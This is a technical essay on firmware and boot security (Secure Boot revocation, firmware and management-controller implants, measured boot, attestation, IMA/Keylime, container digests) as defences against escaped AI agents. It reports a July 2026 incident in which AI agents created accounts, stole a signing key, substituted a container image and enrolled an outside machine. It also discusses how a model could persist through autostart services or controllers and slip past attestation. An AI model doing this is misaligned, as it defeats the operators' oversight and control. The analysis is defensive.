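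Nothing in the start-up process could have caught the mistake, because nothing checks a root of trust. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the firmware compares signatures only with the keys it already stores, and has no automatic check that those keys are suitable for a finished product. The remedy was new firmware, or a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the platform key. Supermicro, a large server maker, said its latest firmware was unaffected, while Intel said it no longer supported its affected products. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025, so manufacturers seem to have stopped making the mistake, but old machines that nobody has updated still have the bad keys.

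Leaked Boot Guard keys are harder to deal with. The hash that identifies the key is fixed in the hardware, which stops an attacker from changing the root of trust but also means the manufacturer can't easily replace a leaked key on machines it has already sold. Matrosov and Pagani describe three leaks. One in 2022 exposed five Boot Guard keys and a key of another type, and affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. A ransomware attack on the computer maker MSI in 2023 exposed four Boot Guard keys and affected 116 of its devices. In 2025 they confirmed that two more had leaked from an update package for Clevo computers, and found that 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices used them.

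### Forgotten programs

In July 2026, ESET disclosed 11 old shims that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. They came from older versions of Linux, including Red Hat and Oracle releases, and from tools for diagnosing PCs and wiping disks. One belonged to the exam system of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. All were version 0.9 or earlier. The shims had known flaws and accepted other old programs that were also flawed.

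ESET says most UEFI machines were exposed, though it gives no count, because the shims would run on any machine that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' software. One exception was a class of high-security Windows 11 PCs that should have this certificate turned off by default. ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC in February 2026, and Microsoft added them to dbx in its update of 9 June.

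Schneier (2026), in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, quotes a press report that Secure Boot had been "trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years". That fairly describes what was possible, since at least one of the shims dated from 2013, but it is less informative about how many attackers bypassed Secure Boot. They would have needed administrator access and an idea of which forgotten shim to look for, and ESET does not report any attacks that used them.

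More such shims may turn up beyond these 11. Since 2017, a public record has listed shims that outside reviewers vet before Microsoft signs them. Earlier shims have no such record, and ESET says nobody can reliably say how many of them machines still trust.

Hardware makers, as well as Microsoft, sign programs that run before the operating system starts. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (18 June 2026) listed 12 that companies including Acer, AMD, ASUS and Gigabyte had signed with their own keys. Eleven were versions of the UEFI shell, a command line that technicians use before the operating system starts. The programs worked as designed, but signing them was a mistake because they could change memory or security settings, and anyone who obtained a copy could then do the same.

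Only machines with the relevant maker's certificate in db were exposed, and CERT/CC gives no total. The main fix is again an update to dbx, along with corrected software. Gigabyte said it would remove its tool from its update packages, and AMD said the affected product was too old for security support. CERT/CC had notified 27 vendors and projects about three months before publication, and it still listed 20 of them as "unknown". Supermicro said the problem did not apply to its products.

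### What expiry does

Three of Microsoft's 2011 certificates expired in 2026. The certificate for updates to db and dbx expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows bootloader on 19 October. The old programs did not stop working on those dates, so the forgotten shims still have to be revoked.

ESET explains that Secure Boot ignores the certificate's expiry date. The firmware checks whether db contains the signer and whether dbx blocks the signer or the program. If the firmware enforced the date, many working computers would have failed to start that summer. To revoke the old programs, someone has to add their hashes, or the certificate itself, to dbx. Adding the certificate would block all the forgotten shims at once, but also every legitimate program that has only the old signature.

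Certificate expiry can make an old machine less safe. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the 2023 replacement certificates will start normally and still receive ordinary Windows updates, but will get no new revocations or fixes for its start-up software. It will keep accepting old start-up programs, including any whose flaws researchers have yet to find. Red Hat says Linux machines will also keep starting, and it has issued new shims with signatures from more than one certificate.

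### What Secure Boot would stop a model from doing

Secure Boot is a good defence against altered start-up code if the firmware is genuine and its revocation list (dbx) is up to date. A small downloader like BlackLotus could fetch a deleted model again, but Secure Boot would stop it from running before the operating system unless the attacker had a signed program to exploit.

Secure Boot also makes a reinstallation more trustworthy. When an administrator wipes a disk and installs a fresh system, the firmware checks the installer, and later the new bootloader and kernel. The administrator can then be fairly confident that no altered program is running first and interfering with the new system. Secure Boot does not protect against implants in the firmware chip, which can run before it checks anything.

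A model with administrator rights has easier ways to persist than tampering with the boot process. Microsoft notes that attackers typically use the BlackLotus flaw to keep control of a device they can already access. The new accounts and stolen signing key that OpenAI's agents relied on would still have worked after a restart with Secure Boot on.

If an agent added a copy of a model to the list of services that start automatically, a genuine kernel would launch it after every restart. Secure Boot also makes its checks only at start-up, so a server that runs for six months without restarting is not checked during that time.

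Secure Boot does not stop a computer's owner from running a stolen model, because a standard Linux system can run the model without any change to the Secure Boot keys or settings.

### Stricter designs and their costs

Defenders can reply that these are weaknesses of the default settings, which an organisation can make stricter. It could install its own platform key, remove the certificates of Microsoft and the hardware makers from db, and sign its own bootloaders and kernels. Machines set up this way would have rejected the 11 shims, the hardware makers' tools and the old Windows files that BlackLotus used. Replacing the platform key would also have removed any test key. This is a strong argument for owner-held keys, at least in a large data centre with a specialist security team.

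Accelerators and network cards often have their own small start-up programs, many of them signed by Microsoft. Under the 2011 certificate, an owner who wanted to accept these programs also had to accept other companies' bootloaders. Microsoft now uses separate certificates for the two groups, according to Eclypsium, a firmware security company. The operator of a Linux cluster could therefore accept the cards' programs without accepting those bootloaders, and sign its own bootloader. It would also have to protect its signing keys better than several manufacturers protected theirs.

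Owner-held keys do not affect what happens after the kernel starts, but an operator can extend the checks to applications through allow-listing, where the kernel runs only programs that have an accepted signature or appear on an approved list. An operator would have no reason to allow software for running large models on a database server, so an agent that broke in could not start a copy of itself there in the usual way.

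Allow-listing is weaker where people write programs. Much AI research is in Python, and Python code runs inside another program, the interpreter. If the list approves the interpreter but does not cover scripts, an agent can write any script and have the interpreter run it. Because model weights are data rather than programs, a list of approved programs also would not stop approved software from loading a stolen model. The operator could require signatures on scripts and weights too, but then nearly everything researchers produce would need to be signed.

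The iPhone has a very strict design. Apple controls the start-up keys, and each app needs a signature that Apple's system accepts. The owner can't normally change this policy, so an attacker gains less by persuading or deceiving the owner. This design suits a device whose owner mostly installs finished apps from one store, but it would be a poor fit for a research cluster, whose whole purpose is to run code that nobody has run before.

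Suppose 200 researchers at a laboratory, helped by AI agents, each produce 20 new versions of programs a day. If a human reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 4,000 signature requests, the reviews take about 670 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 80 people. The laboratory would almost certainly automate the signing instead, but an automatic service would also sign a model's code if it passed the tests.

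Changing the start-up policy would also have drawbacks. A new revocation cannot stop a program that is already running, so operators would have to restart machines, possibly interrupting training runs that last for weeks. In a cluster with thousands of identical servers, a single mistaken revocation could prevent all of them from starting.

These drawbacks are much smaller on machines that only serve finished models, because their software changes less often and a short list of approved programs is realistic. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues similarly separates its weight enclaves from the environments where models run experiments. This puts the strictest checks around the weights, but the models run their experiments under the loosest rules about code.

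## Firmware implants and signed firmware updates

Secure Boot is part of the firmware, so an intruder who can rewrite the firmware can switch it off. Makers can't make all firmware unchangeable, because they need to be able to fix its flaws. But every way of installing a legitimate update could also be used to install an implant. The known implants survived reinstallation of the operating system, and several would have survived replacement of the disk.

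### How an update should work

A well-designed update process combines a signature check, write protection and rollback protection.

The signature check works much like the one in Secure Boot, except that the machine runs it before installing new firmware rather than at each start-up.

Write protection stops other software from bypassing this check. Start-up firmware sits in a memory chip, and a program that can write directly to the chip doesn't need the update process. The machine should therefore keep the chip locked and let only trusted update code unlock it. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) explains that PCs have such locks, but that they are off until the firmware turns them on. If the firmware's developers forget this step or get it wrong, the chip stays open to unauthorised changes however good the signature check is.

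Rollback protection stops attackers from reinstalling old versions, whose signatures stay valid after the maker has fixed their flaws. The machine can store a minimum version number and refuse anything lower, as the Linux shim does for bootloaders. This also prevents an owner who installs a faulty update from going back to the version that worked.

### Protect, detect, recover

The main US guidance on firmware assumes that these protections will sometimes fail. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018; NIST SP 800-193) describes mechanisms for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from attacks quickly and securely. Earlier NIST guidelines covered only the main start-up firmware. The newer ones cover all the firmware on a machine, according to *Asset*, part of an online guide for firmware developers.

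Signed updates and a locked chip serve the first duty, protection. For detection, the machine has to check its firmware before running it, which Intel Boot Guard does on many PCs. For recovery, it needs a good copy of the firmware and has to check that copy's signature too. *Signed Recovery*, from the same guide, points out that without recovery an attacker could put a machine permanently out of action. A server that detects corrupted firmware but can't repair it will refuse to start, which prevents the corrupted firmware from running but leaves the owner without a working server.

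According to the firmware supplier AMI (American Megatrends), the guidelines class a machine as "protected" if all its critical devices meet the rules on protection, even if it can't fully repair itself. A machine is "recoverable" if all its critical devices can detect corruption and recover from it, and "resilient" only if they meet every guideline.

The condition that covers "all its critical devices" is hard to meet when a server's parts come from several makers. The guidelines are also voluntary, so a data centre that does not ask for resilient servers may not get them. Regenscheid suggests that buyers use the guidelines when choosing what to buy.

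The component that checks and repairs the firmware should also be independent of that firmware. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for hardware roots of trust, are attempts to provide such a component. Several of the implants described below succeeded on machines without one.

### Implants in disks and start-up firmware

In February 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a group of attackers, which it named Equation, that could rewrite hard disk firmware. Kaspersky (2015) called the group's malware the first known to be able to infect hard drives. The group had been active since at least 2001, and Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) counts more than 500 victims worldwide, including governments, telecommunications companies and nuclear researchers. The group used the module that rewrites disk firmware against only a few of them.

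The altered firmware survived formatting and reinstallation, and it gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the disk. Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module that installed it, apparently from 2010 and 2013. The later version worked on 12 categories of drive, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. Kaspersky found the modules while analysing the group's other malware, not by inspecting disks.

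A disk's own firmware handles any request to read or replace it, so there was no independent check. Kaspersky explained in a post for general readers that the owner of an infected disk could therefore neither verify the firmware nor reliably overwrite it. It was easier and cheaper to throw the disk away.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible. Kaspersky's report did not mention the agency (Woodward, 2015, *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years*), but news reports soon did. Kaspersky found that the group had exploited two flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and concluded that the group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same or working closely together. According to EFF, a digital-rights organisation, Reuters then quoted an anonymous former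 NSA employee who said the agency had developed the group's malware.

LoJax, which ESET disclosed in 2018, was the first implant researchers found in the start-up firmware of a victim's PC. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe. The attackers had altered LoJack, a legitimate program for tracing stolen laptops. LoJack has a component in the firmware so that a thief can't remove it by wiping the disk, and the attackers' version survived reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk in the same way. Most victims probably had only the Windows part of LoJax, but ESET confirmed the firmware part on at least one machine.

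In May 2018 Arbor Networks, another security company, reported copies of LoJack that contacted an attacker's server. Alongside some of these copies, ESET found tools for reading and rewriting firmware. It extracted the implant from one of the tools, then searched for it with a new firmware scanner in its products.

The machine's write protection failed. ESET concluded that either the victim's firmware had not set the locks properly or the chipset was older than the most effective lock, which Intel introduced around 2008. The attackers' tool would have failed on a properly configured modern machine. Secure Boot would not have stopped the attack, but a properly configured Boot Guard would have prevented the machine from starting after the firmware was changed.

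ESET linked LoJax with high confidence to Sednit, a group also known as Fancy Bear, because most of the affected systems had traces of other Sednit tools and some of the servers LoJax used had earlier supported Sednit malware. The US Department of Justice has blamed the group for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. ESET does not attribute attacks to governments, and it uses "Sednit" to mean only a set of software and its network infrastructure.

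Kaspersky published a second case, MosaicRegressor, in October 2020 and two more in 2022. The first of those two was MoonBounce, which Kaspersky found on a single machine in spring 2021 using a firmware scanner it had built into its products in 2019. MoonBounce could survive a formatted or replaced disk, and it left no traces on the disk because its later stages ran only in memory. Other machines on the same network had related but more ordinary malware. One target of the wider campaign was an organisation that controlled several transport-technology companies.

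Kaspersky could not determine how the attackers changed the firmware, but thought they did it remotely. It told a reader that the machine supported neither Boot Guard nor a TPM. It attributed the attack, with medium to high confidence, to APT41 or a closely affiliated group. Other researchers widely describe APT41 as Chinese-speaking, and the United States indicted several of its alleged members in 2020.

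*CosmicStrand*, a Kaspersky report also from 2022, describes a firmware implant on the computers of private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia who used the free version of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Kaspersky could not connect these people to any organisation or industry, so it is unclear why anyone would use such an elaborate tool on them. The implant could survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. All the infected firmware came from Gigabyte or ASUS motherboards of one design family, which suggests a shared flaw.

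Kaspersky never learned how the attackers got in, so it is unknown which safeguard failed. The Chinese company Qihoo 360, which had written about an early version of CosmicStrand in 2017, reported that one person might have bought a second-hand motherboard with the implant already on it. Kaspersky could not confirm this. It attributed CosmicStrand to an unidentified Chinese-speaking group, mainly because the implant shares code with MyKings, a botnet with Chinese-language traces.

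### Management controllers

An intruder can also get beneath a server's operating system through its management controller. The controller keeps working when the server is off, and administrators of large data centres use it to reinstall operating systems and rescue machines that won't start. An intruder who takes it over therefore has control of one of the main tools for cleaning up after an intrusion.

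In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a Tehran security firm, disclosed an implant called iLOBleed in iLO, the management controller on HPE's servers. The firm had investigated several incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The implant survived reinstallation of the operating system. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, the implant displayed a fake update and then a false version number. The fake screens were out of date because HPE had since redesigned the real ones.

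By the time Amnpardaz discovered the implant, the attackers had set it to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly, so that a reinstalled server would lose its data again. Amnpardaz considered this a blunder, because destroying data invites an investigation and the implant must have been expensive to make.

HPE (2022) responded that the implant affected only iLO 4, an older generation, and that HPE had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017. This seems to blame customers who had not updated. A member of the Amnpardaz team disagreed in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum. He wrote that an infected controller would fake the update, and that a clean, fully updated one would still accept the older, flawed firmware. The newer iLO 5 could refuse older versions, but only if owners turned this setting on. He also wrote that owners had no trusted way to check a controller's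 firmware, and Amnpardaz later published a scanner to do this.

If he was right, HPE fixed the flaw but left rollback protection, detection and recovery inadequate. Recovery failed because the infected firmware controlled the process for replacing it.

No one has publicly established who was behind iLOBleed. SecurityWeek reported that the implant's sophistication suggested a well-resourced group. It also noted suspicions that the United States and Israel had launched earlier attacks on Iran, but those suspicions are not evidence about this case.

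NVIDIA's more recent *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* gives a better idea of how much an intruder could do from a controller. Without source code, NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 flaws in a firmware package that is common in data centres, and wrote working exploits for nine of them. They gained full access to the controller, and from there they reached the server's operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that server, so they did not have to defeat it, but a separate test confirmed that the controller could turn Secure Boot off.

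AMI, which supplied the firmware, fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers. NVIDIA advises operators to keep management controllers on an isolated network, never expose them to the internet, install updates promptly and monitor the controllers for unexpected changes. The advice also applies to NVIDIA's own DGX H100 AI servers, which have management controllers.

Attackers were already exploiting a flaw of this kind in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, which let them take over a controller remotely without logging in. On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws with evidence of active exploitation, and US federal agencies had to fix it by a set date. Eclypsium had disclosed the flaw that March, and its *A Historic First* reports that no flaw in a management controller had appeared in the catalogue before.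 CISA's notice does not identify the victims or describe what the attackers did, so it is evidence that somebody broke into controllers but not that they left implants there.

Eclypsium says an attacker with such access could, for example, change the server's firmware, permanently damage its hardware, or make it restart endlessly until operators went to the machine to stop it. The company sells products for finding these problems, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but NVIDIA's exercise supports the central claim about control of the server. In 2019 Eclypsium also showed that malicious controller firmware on a rented physical server could remain there when the next customer took over. Wiping only the disks between customers would not remove it.

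Signed updates are supposed to prevent this, but manufacturers can struggle to get the signature check right. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) describes Supermicro's attempts to repair the check on its controllers. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but by May Binarly's researchers had found a way round it and a similar flaw in a second version of the check. Supermicro released fixes for both in September, the researchers got round those in October, and Supermicro released another set in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), who wrote up the latest round for Binarly, said he hoped his post, the third in the series, would be the last.

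In each round, the controller could accept altered firmware as genuine. Binarly warns that this would give an attacker complete control of the controller and access to the server's operating system, and that the attacker's access could survive a controller restart. The attacker would first need administrator rights on the controller, or need to trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware. Supermicro rated both the latest flaws high severity and published the fixed version for each affected motherboard.

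Supermicro did not replace its signing keys on the two models that Binarly examined, so old, flawed firmware versions still have valid signatures. Other changes currently stop anyone from reinstalling them, but Matrosov and Pagani warn that this could become possible again. A fix also protects only the servers that receive it, and NIST remarked when it released SP 800-193 that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware.

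Part of the difficulty is the firmware's size. Binarly counted about 8.9 million lines of code in the controller firmware it examined, more than in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

Many controllers are also vulnerable and easy to reach. In August 2026 HD Moore, the founder of the network-scanning company runZero, presented more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from makers including HPE, Supermicro, Huawei, Lenovo and Dell, TechSpot reported. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, among the affected software. Moore found 86,000 controllers that anyone on the internet could contact, and 54% of them (roughly 46,000) had at least one critical flaw, according to Eclypsium's podcast episode *Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities*. He counted another 120,000 inside company networks, where 29% (roughly 35,000) were affected. The true number of vulnerable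 controllers inside company networks is probably far higher than 35,000, because that figure seems to cover only runZero's customers.

Another company, Lava, had found 36,872 exposed controllers about a week earlier, some of them in AI data centres (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). The two counts may differ because the companies scanned in different ways. Eclypsium's Chase Snyder said on the podcast that so little changes partly because ransomware is easier to explain to a company's leadership than a small computer inside every server.

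An AI agent that has broken into a company's network would probably find it easier to get beneath the operating system through a controller with a known flaw than through a properly locked firmware chip. The agents in the July 2026 incident were inside such networks for days, although neither OpenAI nor METR describes them attacking a controller. An isolated management network would keep most agents away from the controllers, but a server can often communicate with its own controller internally, so operators also need to install the updates.

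### Why so few implants are known

Researchers have published only a handful of firmware implants in more than a decade. Either attackers rarely use them, or defenders rarely find them.

There is good evidence that attackers usually prefer easier methods than firmware implants. Kaspersky estimated in 2015 that disk implants took months of work and millions in investment, because each drive model is different and the attacker needs internal documents that manufacturers rarely release. It expected the technique to remain very rare. The start-up implants were also tied to specific firmware or hardware. The LoJax tool ESET recovered fitted one firmware image, and CosmicStrand was found only on motherboards with one chipset. A small mistake in such code can stop the computer from starting, which cuts off the attacker's access and alerts the owner. ESET was confident that Sednit used LoJax much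 less often than its other malware, and thought the group reserved the firmware part for important organisations.

Binarly has a collection of about 80,000 start-up firmware images, and Matrosov and Pagani report that 98% of the firmware released in 2025 has at least one high-severity flaw, although the average number per image is falling. Many of these flaws may be hard to use for an implant, but a lack of flaws is probably not what holds attackers back. If attackers mostly leave firmware alone, the most likely reason is that stolen passwords and ordinary malware already get them what they want.

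The published cases may instead be the ones where something went wrong for the attacker. Amnpardaz found iLOBleed after the attackers had begun destroying data. ESET found LoJax by investigating other malware that had used known servers. CosmicStrand seems to have been in use since late 2016, about two years before anyone published a case of a start-up implant on a victim's machine. Kaspersky called the series of discoveries evidence of "a blind spot in our industry" and asked what the same attackers might be using now. The scanners that found MoonBounce and confirmed LoJax are recent, and they check only the computers of the companies' customers. Few comparable tools exist for disks and management controllers.

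Both readings can be partly true. The evidence against widespread use is much stronger than the evidence against careful, selective use. Antivirus scanners would very likely have reported an implant on hundreds of thousands of PCs, but one on fifty well-chosen servers could easily have escaped notice, especially if it was in a management controller.

The record may also be a poor guide to AI models. The known implants came from groups that wanted to watch or damage their targets over long periods, whereas the agents in 2026 were trying to finish tasks within hours or days and had little reason to prepare to survive a clean-up. Kaspersky assumed human engineers in its cost estimate, and an attacker with capable AI agents might need much less time and money.

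However, an operator that bought servers with a hardware root of trust, configured them properly and kept the controllers updated would have avoided much of what researchers have documented, at least in start-up firmware. The LoJax tool would have failed on a modern PC with its locks set, and the machine infected with MoonBounce lacked the hardware check that Kaspersky recommends against such attacks.

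### What fits on a firmware chip

An implant can be small enough to fit easily on a firmware chip. The infected component in CosmicStrand took up 97 kilobytes, including the legitimate code that the attackers had modified, and the BlackLotus bootkit was about the same size.

Model weights don't fit on the chip that stores a computer's firmware. The 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller model in Palisade Research's experiment, would fill nearly 1,700 chips of 32 megabytes. Developers can compress weights to about half a byte each, which reduces quality somewhat, but the model would still need more than 400 chips. At that size per weight, one chip could hold at most 64 million weights, about half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and they would leave no room for the firmware that starts the computer.

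An implant on such a chip could therefore preserve a foothold but not the model, which it would have to fetch from elsewhere. The start-up implants LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand similarly relied on code for downloading further software from the attackers' servers. CosmicStrand's servers appear to have been online only for limited periods, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers may have used the infected machines for no more than a few months, even though the implant could have lasted as long as the computer.

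If defenders miss an implant but delete every copy of the weights it could reach, or block its connections, it has no model to restore. It could still do harm without one, as iLOBleed did when it repeatedly wiped disks.

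## Measured boot and remote attestation: proving what a machine is running

When a firmware implant or a forgotten bootloader gets past a machine's own checks, the owner usually gets no warning. Measured boot lets another machine detect such changes. Each start-up stage records a hash of the next stage in a protected chip before running it. The other machine can later request a signed copy of the record and compare it with what the owner expects. Measured boot doesn't block anything by itself, but it exposes altered or outdated start-up code better than Secure Boot does. It is just as weak as Secure Boot against a model that does its damage with approved software.

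### The TPM's registers

The protected chip is usually a TPM. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace its design to the fact that malware can turn off antivirus software that has the same privileges. The designers therefore wanted a record, kept outside main memory, of what a machine had started. They also wanted the chip to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it a passive device that only responds to commands from the machine's software. The standard has changed a good deal since 2013 (the latest version in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026), but the basic mechanism is the same.

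The TPM has a set of platform configuration registers, each of which holds one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only send the chip a measurement, and the chip then updates the register by a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The registers used for start-up begin at zero when the hardware starts. If f, b and k are the hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel, a three-stage start-up gives:

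R1 = H(0 ‖ f)

R2 = H(R1 ‖ b)

R3 = H(R2 ‖ k)

A simplified example replaces the hash with a rule that multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If the register starts at 0 and the firmware measures 12, the bootloader 30 and the kernel 45, the register's value becomes 12, then 13, then 35.

Suppose an intruder alters the bootloader, so its measurement becomes 31. The firmware records this before the bootloader runs, and the register goes to 14 instead of 13. Recording the unaltered kernel's measurement then changes the register to 42, so the final value is still wrong.

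The altered bootloader measures the kernel, so it could send the chip a false number. Under the toy rule, sending 38 instead of 45 would bring the register back to 35. A real hash function has no such shortcut. With SHA-256, a common choice, finding a measurement that restores the register to its expected value would take about 2^256 guesses. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software also can't remove an earlier measurement, because the hash is one-way. The intruder could clear the register by restarting the machine, but the firmware would then measure the altered bootloader again.

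The order of the measurements also affects the result. If the kernel's 45 came before the bootloader's 30, the toy register would end at 24 instead of 35. This is useful because a program may be able to interfere with a security tool if it starts before the tool, but not if it starts afterwards.

Measured boot and remote attestation both depend on the first measurement being accurate. The TPM hashes whatever numbers it receives, so an implant in the code that takes the first measurement could send the numbers for clean firmware. Osborn and Challener say this code should be completely write-protected. An implant in firmware that runs later would change a register's value, provided the earlier code measures that firmware.

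Osborn and Challener call measured boot "much more comprehensive" than Secure Boot, which is a fair description of its coverage. Secure Boot accepts an outdated bootloader until someone revokes it, whereas under measured boot the old version's different hash changes the register's value. But measured boot doesn't stop the old bootloader from running, and the changed value is only useful if someone checks it.

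### How one machine checks another

Remote attestation is a procedure for checking what a machine is running from outside it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published as RFC 9334 by the internet's main standards body, sets out the standard vocabulary. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. One system can be both verifier and relying party.

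Suppose a server in a developer's data centre wants to join a restricted network.

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, which is an unpredictable number for use only once.
2. The server passes the nonce to its TPM. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values together, using a private key reserved for this purpose. The result is a quote.
3. The server sends back the quote, along with a log that lists every measurement in order.
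4. The verifier checks that the signature came from a genuine TPM and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then recomputes the registers from the log. If they match the quote, the log is complete and unaltered, and the verifier compares its entries with its reference values, the hashes of approved software.
5. The relying party, in this case the network equipment, receives the verdict and admits the server or turns it away. In other schemes, it might release a decryption key.

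Without the nonce, an intruder could answer a new request with a quote from before the machine was altered. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a mistake at this step in Veraison, an open-source verifier.

A verifier can confirm that a TPM is genuine because the manufacturer vouches for its key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this is often not enough to admit a machine to a network, since a company may not want to admit every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Their warning applies to an incident in July 2026, when agents enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. A rented server with a genuine TPM and approved software might have passed a check of its software alone. To keep it out, the verifier would also have needed a list of the company's own machines.

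### Changes after start-up

A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have generated the measurements long before it signs them. If a server has run for six months without restarting, a quote it signs today describes what it loaded six months ago. That quote would not reveal an intruder who exploited a flaw in a running service last week. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's trusted execution environments, similarly warns that attesting the initial state "says nothing about runtime state".

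A partial remedy is to keep measuring after start-up. The Linux kernel can do this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which the kernel documentation's *ima policy* (2008) describes as keeping a list of hashes of executables and other sensitive files. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, when a program first opens a file covered by the owner's policy, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it. The log's first entry is a combined hash of the start-up registers, which links the log to the record of the boot.

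Suppose an agent breaks into a running server and installs a new program. If the policy covers the file, the kernel records the program before running it. The agent can't remove that record from the register, even if it later gains full control of the kernel. If it deletes the log entry, the log will no longer match the quote.

Keylime, an open-source system, repeatedly collects quotes and compares the log with a list of approved files. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a machine that uses an unlisted file goes into a "failed state". *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured the response time for customers who rent whole physical servers. Keylime detected a violation in under a second, and the full response, including cutting the server's encrypted connections to the customer's other servers, took about three seconds.

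That is fast enough to be useful against an AI agent. The plug-ins that agents installed on OpenAI's package server went unnoticed for days. A system like Keylime might have flagged them within seconds, if its policy covered plug-ins and its list was accurate.

However, IMA misses a lot. It measures a file when a program first opens it, so it does not detect later changes to the copy in memory. It also doesn't cover every kind of text file that can affect what a program does. *PDRIMA* (2025) lists later systems that extend IMA to some of these files and to containers, but notes that all of them still depend on a correct kernel. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection by Keylime and IMA, and reports that automatically generated policies reduce these problems.

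New accounts and stolen keys are even harder to catch this way. An administrator account is typically an entry in a database that changes all day for legitimate reasons, so the database has no single correct hash to check against. When an agent copies a key to another machine, no file changes on the first one.

### Keeping the approved list correct

Someone also has to maintain the reference values. Keylime provides a script for making a list of approved files, but describes it as only a guide and encourages operators to work out their own process. Keylime's *Attestation Security* adds that the security of any attestation service depends heavily on how it is deployed.

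Ordinary updates cause much of the trouble, because a security patch changes files and the new hashes are not on the list. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes monitoring systems that report such patches as violations, and Ruffin and colleagues also found that unexpected updates caused false alarms. If 2,000 servers install the same patch overnight and all fail attestation in the morning, a server that also contains an intruder's program will not stand out. A tired administrator might approve everything the servers report, including that program.

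Accepting signatures as well as known hashes helps with this. The 2021 system attached signatures to the files that an update changes, so a verifier could recognise them as legitimate. Machines could then safely install 99.76% of the packages in the two main collections for Alpine, a small version of Linux. As with Secure Boot, though, old and flawed files keep their valid signatures, so a verifier that accepts signatures also has to check versions.

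The list is also a target, because an agent that can edit it, or get a package signed, can have its own program approved. The verifier will then report that program as legitimate. A laboratory that gives AI agents routine administrative work should probably not give them the job of maintaining the list.

A hash is meaningless to an outsider who doesn't know what software produced it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same public source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. An outsider can then read the code, compile it and check that its hash matches the measurement. This exposes a secretly substituted program, but somebody still has to notice any flaws in the published source.

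### Container images

Start-up measurements and Secure Boot's checks both normally end before containers run, so container images need separate checks. Operators often refer to an image by a label such as "trainer, version 4", but the label does not guarantee what the image contains.

An image's digest is a hash that identifies its exact contents. If an operator's instructions specify the digest as well as the label, a machine can check the image it has downloaded and reject it if the digest doesn't match. This would have stopped the substituted image in the July 2026 incident from starting on any machine that made the check.

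Checking for a publisher's signature lets a machine accept new releases without being reconfigured, but it also lets in old releases with known flaws. A fixed digest allows only one version, so the operator has to update it for every release. That is manageable for software that serves a finished model, but tedious for researchers who rebuild their images many times a day.

Both checks run before the container starts, so they don't detect a program that an intruder adds after that. The operator also has to protect the instructions that contain the expected digest. An agent with administrator rights over the cluster, which OpenAI's agents gained on 19 July, could probably replace the digest or turn off the check. Keeping the digest and the check on a separate system that the agents can't administer would make this much harder.

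### Approved software that behaves badly

Suppose a developer serves a model on a machine whose firmware, kernel, container image and weights all match their reference values. The model uses an account management tool, which it has permission to use, to create an administrator account for itself. A verifier that requests quotes before, during and after this will accept all three, because the machine has loaded only approved software.

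Checking the digest of the substituted container image would have produced the wrong hash, because the agents had changed the software. But a hash can't show that a model is misusing a permitted tool, because the software's hash is the same whether the model behaves well or badly. *AMD SEV-SNP* calls a measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion".

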